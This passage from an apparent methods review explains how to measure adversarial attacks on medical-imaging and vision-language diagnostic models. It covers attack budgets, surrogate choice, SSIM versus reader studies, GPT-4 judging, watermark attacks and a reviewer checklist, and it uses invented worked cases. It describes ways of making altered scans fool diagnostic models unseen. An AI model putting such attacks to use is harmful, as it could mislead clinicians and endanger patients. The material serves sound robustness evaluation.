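Until someone does, the correlation of −0.11 is weak evidence about models that hospitals might use. In studies of trained models, the budget clearly matters. In Bortsova and colleagues' PGD tests, the retinal AUC fell from 0.72 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.34 at 0.06. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) attacked a program that stands in for a human reader when engineers adjust CT settings. The success rate rose quickly between budgets of about 0.002 and 0.05, reaching a maximum of roughly 75%. At much larger budgets, severe distortion became the main effect.

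### When an attack fails

A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. A model is robust if no change within the budget alters its decision, but a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such a change. A small test adds further doubt, because even if none of 50 attacked images changes the model's decision, the attack's true success rate could still be about 6%.

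Researchers have often thought a defence was strong when the attack they tested it with was weak. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that even after guidelines for testing defences appeared, 13 newly published defences turned out to be less robust than first reported.

Bortsova and colleagues' results show how much the choice of surrogate can matter. Their retinal models with ImageNet pre-training had an AUC of 0.94 on clean photographs. Attacks built on a surrogate with a different design and no pre-training lowered it only to 0.86. When the surrogate had the same design as the target and was also pre-trained, the AUC fell to 0.00, so every diseased photograph scored below every healthy one. A researcher who had tried only the first surrogate might have called these models robust.

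Mamede and colleagues found a similar gap across 60 deepfake detectors. They counted only images that the target detector had recognised as manipulated before the attack, at a threshold fixed on validation data. The average success rate across all the other detectors as surrogates was 7.21% for one attack method and 19.52% for another. They then excluded surrogates that shared the target's basic network or its full set of manipulated training images, and counted an image as a success if any remaining surrogate fooled the target with either method. The success rate still rose to 64.48%.

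That figure is the most an attacker could achieve with the permitted surrogates and these two methods. It comes from choosing the best of 60 or 80 altered versions of each image after seeing the target model's outputs, which an attacker who can submit a scan only once couldn't do. The average understates what a competent attacker could achieve, because it includes surrogates that such an attacker would avoid. Reporting both figures gives readers a range.

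Several checks can reveal a weak attack. In a white-box test, a many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack. This needn't hold for transferred attacks. At a budget of 0.02, Bortsova and colleagues' one-step attack lowered the retinal AUC to 0.44, while the many-step PGD attack lowered it only to 0.56. If the model has a defence, the attacker in the test should know about it and try to get around it.

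*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. Researchers build a model as similar as possible to the defended one, except that they make it fail on one altered image within the budget. They then run the same attack on this model. If the attack can't find that image, its failure to fool the original model is poor evidence that the original is robust.

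### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so there may be no score to compare with a threshold. An attacked model might name a different disease, describe the same one as mild instead of severe, or rephrase its original answer. Researchers have to decide which of these changes count as a successful attack.

*When Background Matters* used another language model, GPT-4, to judge whether the attack succeeded. The researchers asked each vision-language model about the clean image and the altered one, using the same prompt and settings, and GPT-4 scored the difference between the answers from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, only a plausible change to a critical diagnostic detail scores 0.9 or more. Rephrasing alone scores 0.2 to 0.3, and an answer that describes a different type of scan or adds unrelated findings scores 0.1 or less.

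These instructions match the researchers' stated goal of causing a wrong but believable diagnosis. A low score therefore doesn't mean the model answered safely. For example, if the model described a chest X-ray as a brain scan, the attack would score close to 0 even though the answer was badly wrong.

The judge also compares the attacked answer with the clean answer rather than with the true findings. If the model first misses a tumour and then reports it after the attack, the judge may count this correction as a success. The dataset includes the true findings for each image, so researchers could have counted only answers that were right at first.

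The meaning of the resulting score is also unclear. The attack scored 0.79 on the InternVL model. The paper sometimes calls this measure a success rate, but it gives no cut-off for turning a score between 0 and 1 into a success or a failure. If 0.79 is an average, it could come from moderate changes to every answer or drastic changes to about four-fifths of them.

The paper combines this measure with image similarity inconsistently. Its formula takes the square root of their product, which would be 0.82 for InternVL, but the main table gives the product itself, 0.67. A later table uses the square root. As a result, when the two tables are compared, the attack on another model, QwenVL, seems to improve from 0.63 to 0.66 after the researchers remove one of the attack's components, although the judge's score falls from 0.74 to 0.52.

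The three medical interns who rated the images' quality also compared the clean and attacked answers for 30 cases per type of scan. Their ratings of the attack averaged 3.94, on a scale where 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. The interns agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This makes their ratings more credible, but the researchers would need to compare them with the GPT-4 judge's scores case by case to show that the two are similar.

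A forced choice is easier to score. In a case study in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to label each chest X-ray as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. The denominator matters here too, because a model guessing among four equally common labels would be wrong 75% of the time without any attack. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) compares answers to medical questions with the correct ones on both clean and PGD-attacked images, so readers can at least see how many errors the model made without the attack.

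However, a forced choice makes a model name a disease even when it would otherwise have answered "I can't tell". Researchers may want to offer "unsure" as an option and decide in advance whether a change from the right diagnosis to "unsure" counts as a successful attack.

Text answers also need a control, because they can change for trivial reasons. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI, then made harmless changes to how it presented each case. On one type of MRI scan, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its diagnosis for 11.1% of patients when the slices came in reverse order and for 3.3% when only the wording of the question changed. An attack that altered 10% of such a model's diagnoses would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary instability. Asking about each clean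 image several times, and once more with shuffled noise added, would show how many changes to expect without an attack.

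## Running the measures together and reporting the result

These tests often give conflicting results for the same image. The table gives four invented cases in which an attacker has altered a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The model reports pneumonia at a score of 0.5 or more. In cases A and B, several readers also compared the altered X-ray with the original.

| Invented case | Change | SSIM | Readers | Pneumonia score | Decision | Heatmap |
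|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | faint noise everywhere | 0.94 | at chance | 0.91 to 0.22 | changed | not made |
| B | local edit | 0.997 | spot it | 0.93 to 0.08 | changed | not made |
| C | faint noise everywhere | 0.99 | not tested | 0.99 to 0.62 | unchanged | not made |
| D | faint noise everywhere | 0.99 | not tested | 0.97 to 0.97 | unchanged | moved |

In case A, the evaluator may claim that the attack changed the decision and that these readers couldn't see the change under these viewing conditions, provided the readers gave enough answers to rule out detection above a margin set in advance. The SSIM of 0.94 doesn't weaken the claim, because the readers' answers are direct evidence about visibility. A paper relying on the 0.985 cut-off would have wrongly rejected this change as visible.

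Case B has the highest SSIM, although its change is the only one that readers are known to see. The score is high because the edit covers a small part of the image. The evaluator may claim that the edit changed the model's decision, but not that it is invisible. If the edit removed the signs of pneumonia, the model may have read the altered X-ray correctly, so the evaluator needs a radiologist to diagnose that X-ray without seeing the original before claiming that the model failed. The edit could still be dangerous, since readers who spot it when comparing the two images might miss it when they see only the altered one.

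In case C the attack failed because the model still predicted pneumonia. However, the attack cut the log-odds of pneumonia by almost 90%, from 4.6 to 0.5, so the evaluator can report a large loss of confidence and could try a slightly larger perturbation budget. The same drop would have counted as a success at a decision threshold of 0.7. Nobody has tested whether people can see the change, and an SSIM of 0.99 isn't enough to tell whether they can.

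Case D shows only that the heatmap is sensitive to this change. Control noise of the same size might change the heatmap just as much. If it doesn't, the evaluator has found an attack on the explanation, which matters where doctors rely on heatmaps, but the model's output is unchanged.

### Counting visibility and success on the same images

A single X-ray like the one in case A can't show how often an attack works, so papers report averages over a test set. The reader then has to assume that the visibility and success figures describe the same images.

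Suppose an attack changes the decision on 40 of 100 eligible X-rays. The 60 with unchanged decisions each have an SSIM of 0.995, and the 40 with changed decisions each have 0.9575. A paper that reported only the overall mean SSIM of 0.98 and the success rate of 40% would make the successful attacks look subtler than they were. Reporting SSIM separately for the two groups avoids this. The correlation that Curl and colleagues reported has a similar limit. They calculated SSIM once for each attack setting and compared settings, so the result can't show whether an attack succeeded on the images it altered most.

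Reader results need the same treatment. In the next example, 70 of 100 decisions change, and readers miss 60 of the 100 alterations.

| | Readers miss the change | Readers see the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Decision unchanged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The rate of unseen success is 40%. The totals alone show only that it lies between 30% and 60%. Multiplying 70% by 60% gives 42%, but that is valid only if visibility and success are independent. They often aren't, because a larger change is usually easier to see and more likely to succeed.

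In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, the edited mammograms fooled the model on 69.1% of eligible images, and before training the five radiologists missed between 29% and 71% of the altered images they saw. The paper doesn't combine the two results. If both rates held for one set of images, the edits would have fooled both the model and the radiologist who missed the most on between 40% and 69% of them. For the radiologist who missed the fewest, the range is 0% to 29%.

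Joint counting also needs a rule for when a change counts as seen. Suppose five readers judge each image and a change counts as seen if at least three flag it. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of flagging a change, it would count as unseen 84% of the time, even though at least one reader would flag it 83% of the time. In many clinics a single radiologist reads the scan, so it may be better to count each image-reader pair separately and record an unseen success whenever the model's decision changed and that reader missed the alteration. Clean images should go through the same rule to show how often it counts them as altered.

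Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, tested the model and a person on the same images. They took 20 tissue patches containing tumour that their model had classified correctly before a PGD attack and wrongly after it. A pathologist who didn't know the labels read two copies of each clean patch and two of each altered patch. The pathologist found the tumour in 17 of the 20 clean patches in one set of copies and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the 20 altered patches in both sets.

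Choosing only successful attacks ensures that the human result applies to images that fooled the model. But the pathologists were asked to diagnose the patches, so the test doesn't support the paper's claim that trained pathologists can't perceive the changes. All 20 patches contained tumour, so a pathologist who said "tumour" every time would have scored 20 on every set. The totals could also hide changes in the diagnosis of individual patches, because the two missed in one set may not be the two missed in another.

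Pal and colleagues likewise kept only the successful images for evaluation. They averaged SSIM over both tasks, which gave 0.908, but reported the clinician's readings separately for each. A reader therefore can't tell whether the images were also altered more in the many-disease task, where the clinician's interpretation changed more often. *When Background Matters* goes further and has its interns give one score for both stealth and harm, so a middling score could mean a subtle change with a harmless answer or an obvious change with a dangerous one.

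### A watermark as an attack

*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) reports accuracy beside SSIM for hundreds of settings. A digital watermark is a message hidden in small changes to an image. Hospitals can use one to protect a patient's details or to reveal tampering, and the paper tests whether it also disrupts a model's diagnosis.

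Their software describes part of a scan with a set of numbers called Krawtchouk moments. To store each bit of the message, it rounds one of these numbers to the nearest point on a grid, and it shifts the grid by half a step if the bit is 1. A coarser grid makes the message easier to recover but alters the scan more. The researchers tested four levels of coarseness (the embedding strength), message lengths from 100 to 1,000 bits, and 81 watermark positions, each set by two coordinates.

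They tested three networks on 3,840 chest X-rays (normal, pneumonia or COVID-19), 3,264 brain MRI scans in four tumour categories, and 2,481 lung CT scans with or without COVID-19. These counts are for the whole datasets. The table gives results for two of the networks, each with the weakest and the strongest watermark.

| Scans | Network | Clean accuracy | Weakest: SSIM | Weakest: accuracy | Strongest: SSIM | Strongest: accuracy |
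|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | DenseNet201 | 96.2% | 0.994 | 95.5% | 0.790 | 82.1% |
| X-ray | MobileNetV2 | 96.8% | 0.994 | 95.3% | 0.790 | 78.7% |
| MRI | DenseNet201 | 71.3% | 0.999 | 69.8% | 0.849 | 55.0% |
| MRI | MobileNetV2 | 77.6% | 0.999 | 76.1% | 0.849 | 54.8% |
| CT | DenseNet201 | 96.6% | 0.992 | 89.1% | 0.830 | 65.8% |
| CT | MobileNetV2 | 92.2% | 0.992 | 80.0% | 0.830 | 51.6% |

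Reporting each loss with its SSIM is more informative than reporting the largest loss and the highest SSIM separately. The paper's conclusion mentions a loss of up to 41% and says the attack works "without being perceived by human eyes". In the table, the 41-point loss, for MobileNetV2 on CT, comes with an SSIM of 0.83, while the loss at an SSIM of 0.992 is 12 points. The abstract's figure of over 50% doesn't match any row, even as a relative loss, which peaks at 44%.

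No reader looked for the watermarks in a controlled test, so the visibility of even the weakest one is unknown. According to the paper, the two DenseNets lost accuracy only when the noise was perceptible.

The pairs also don't show whether the newly misclassified scans were the ones with the lowest SSIM, or how many decisions changed. MobileNetV2's accuracy on CT fell from 92.2% to 80.0%, so the attack succeeded on between 13% and 22% of the scans the model first classified correctly, depending on how many of its original errors the watermark corrected.

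For each combination of strength and length, Apostolidis and Papakostas list only the position that did the most damage. Real watermarking software might always use one position and do much less damage. Picking the worst of 81 results also exaggerates small effects. The X-ray accuracies move in steps of about 0.3 percentage points, which suggests roughly 320 test images, so DenseNet201's fall from 96.2% to 95.5% means it misclassified about two more X-rays. The CT result for MobileNetV2 is much harder to dismiss this way. A suitable control would apply random changes of the same size at all 81 positions and also keep the worst result.

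The SSIM values are nearly always identical for the three networks, even where the most damaging positions differ. Position may barely affect SSIM, or the researchers may have calculated it for another position or averaged it over several. One MRI value also looks like a copying error. At the second-lowest strength, SSIM falls from 0.998 to 0.966 as the message grows to 900 bits, then rises to 0.988 at 1,000 bits, the same value as at the lowest strength.

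The paper compares the watermark with FGSM, PGD and Square Attack, which searches for a harmful change by trial and error. At an SSIM of about 0.85 on CT, the watermark reduced the three networks' accuracy to between 52% and 66%, and Square Attack reduced it to between 54% and 72%. But SSIM favours local changes, and the watermark is local while Square Attack's noise covers the whole scan, so the two may not be equally hard to see at the same score.

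The PGD comparison on CT has a more basic problem. At every budget from 0.03 upwards, one network classified at least 97.5% of the attacked scans correctly, which is higher than the accuracy of any of the three networks on clean scans. An untargeted attack that improves accuracy has probably gone wrong, and it is a poor baseline for judging another attack.

### The order of work

Many of these gaps cannot be filled later, so the evaluator should set the criteria before running any attack. These criteria include the attacker's goal, the decision threshold, which images are eligible, who might look at the file, what "visible" means for them, and the highest detection rate that still counts as invisible. The evaluator should also name the main result in advance, such as the share of attacks that succeed unseen at one perturbation budget. Otherwise it is easy to try many settings and report the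 most impressive one.

The next step is to tune the budget for each kind of scan, using images that are not in the final test set. Bortsova and colleagues advise setting the budget according to the image type, the task and the attack scenario, including whether a person is likely to inspect the image.

The evaluator should then save every altered image in the format the hospital's system uses, reload it, and use the reloaded file for all later measurements. Attack software usually works with fractions of a grey level. Saving the file rounds these fractions, which affects the attack's success rate, as *DMS* (2024) explains.

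*Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding matters most for attacks that make very small changes. Such attacks often stop just past the point where the model's answer changes, and rounding can move the image back across it. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* reports some results at a budget of 0.3/255. If the original pixels are whole grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, rounding to the nearest level erases a change that small. If the decimals are dropped instead, a pixel brightened from 100 to 100.3 returns to 100, but one darkened to 99.7 becomes 99, a change more than three times the stated budget. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that some papers don't mention whether they rounded their images before measuring them.

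Compression can also affect whether an attack works. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports JPEG and JPEG 2000 among others, according to *A Survey on Medical Image Compression* (2025). *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG often undid small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones. JPEG raised the AUC only from 0.44 to 0.46 against the diffusion attack of Pal and colleagues. The evaluator therefore has to test whether compression removes the particular attack being measured.

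As controls, the evaluator next runs clean copies, then shuffled noise, through the same saving and loading steps. The clean copies show whether the file format alone changes any decisions. They also matter for the reader study, because compression can blur a faint liver lesion on CT while the score for the whole image stays high. Without them, a diagnosis changed by compression might be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

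Readers have limited time, so it makes sense for them to review mostly successful attacks. Suppose an attack changes the decision on 700 of 1,000 eligible X-rays. Readers see a random 100 of those 700, mixed with clean X-rays, and miss the change in 57. The rate of unseen success is 0.70 × 0.57, or about 40%. The sample has to be random because a result from the best-looking examples would apply only to those examples.

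Finally, the report should show distributions and intervals. In the example, the 95% interval for the readers' 57% runs from about 47% to 66%, which puts unseen success between 33% and 46%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the 70%. If several images come from one patient, the interval should treat them as a group, because they aren't independent. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* plots the full distribution of its similarity scores to judge how far its attack succeeded. The paper accepts that the false details may not always be very visible, but argues from the wide spread of scores that the attack would still noticeably distort most images. For a classifier, separate plots for changed and unchanged decisions would be even more useful.

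A good summary can be short. One for the invented example might read: "At a budget of 2/255, measured on saved 8-bit files, the attack changed the decision on 70% of 1,000 X-rays that the model had originally classified correctly, while shuffled noise changed it on 3%. Readers viewing single images missed 57 of 100 randomly sampled successful attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of clean X-rays."

### A reviewer's checklist

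| Check that | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| visibility and success come from the same attack setting | combining a faint change with the damage done by a stronger one |
| the paper counts unseen successes image by image | assuming that the unseen changes were the successful ones |
| only images first read correctly count towards success | crediting the attack with the model's own errors |
| the threshold, budget and main result were fixed in advance | reporting the best of many attempts |
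| every measurement uses the saved and reloaded file | testing a change that saving would erase or enlarge |
| SSIM appears for the altered region and the worst images | hiding a local edit or a few bad images in an average |
| readers also judged clean images, and the interval stays below a stated margin | mistaking suspicion for detection, or a small study for proof of invisibility |
| clean copies and shuffled noise went through the same steps | blaming the attack for ordinary image damage |
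| heatmaps and confidence scores keep to one class | mistaking a switch of class for an effect of the attack |
| comparison attacks actually lower accuracy | beating an attack that didn't work |
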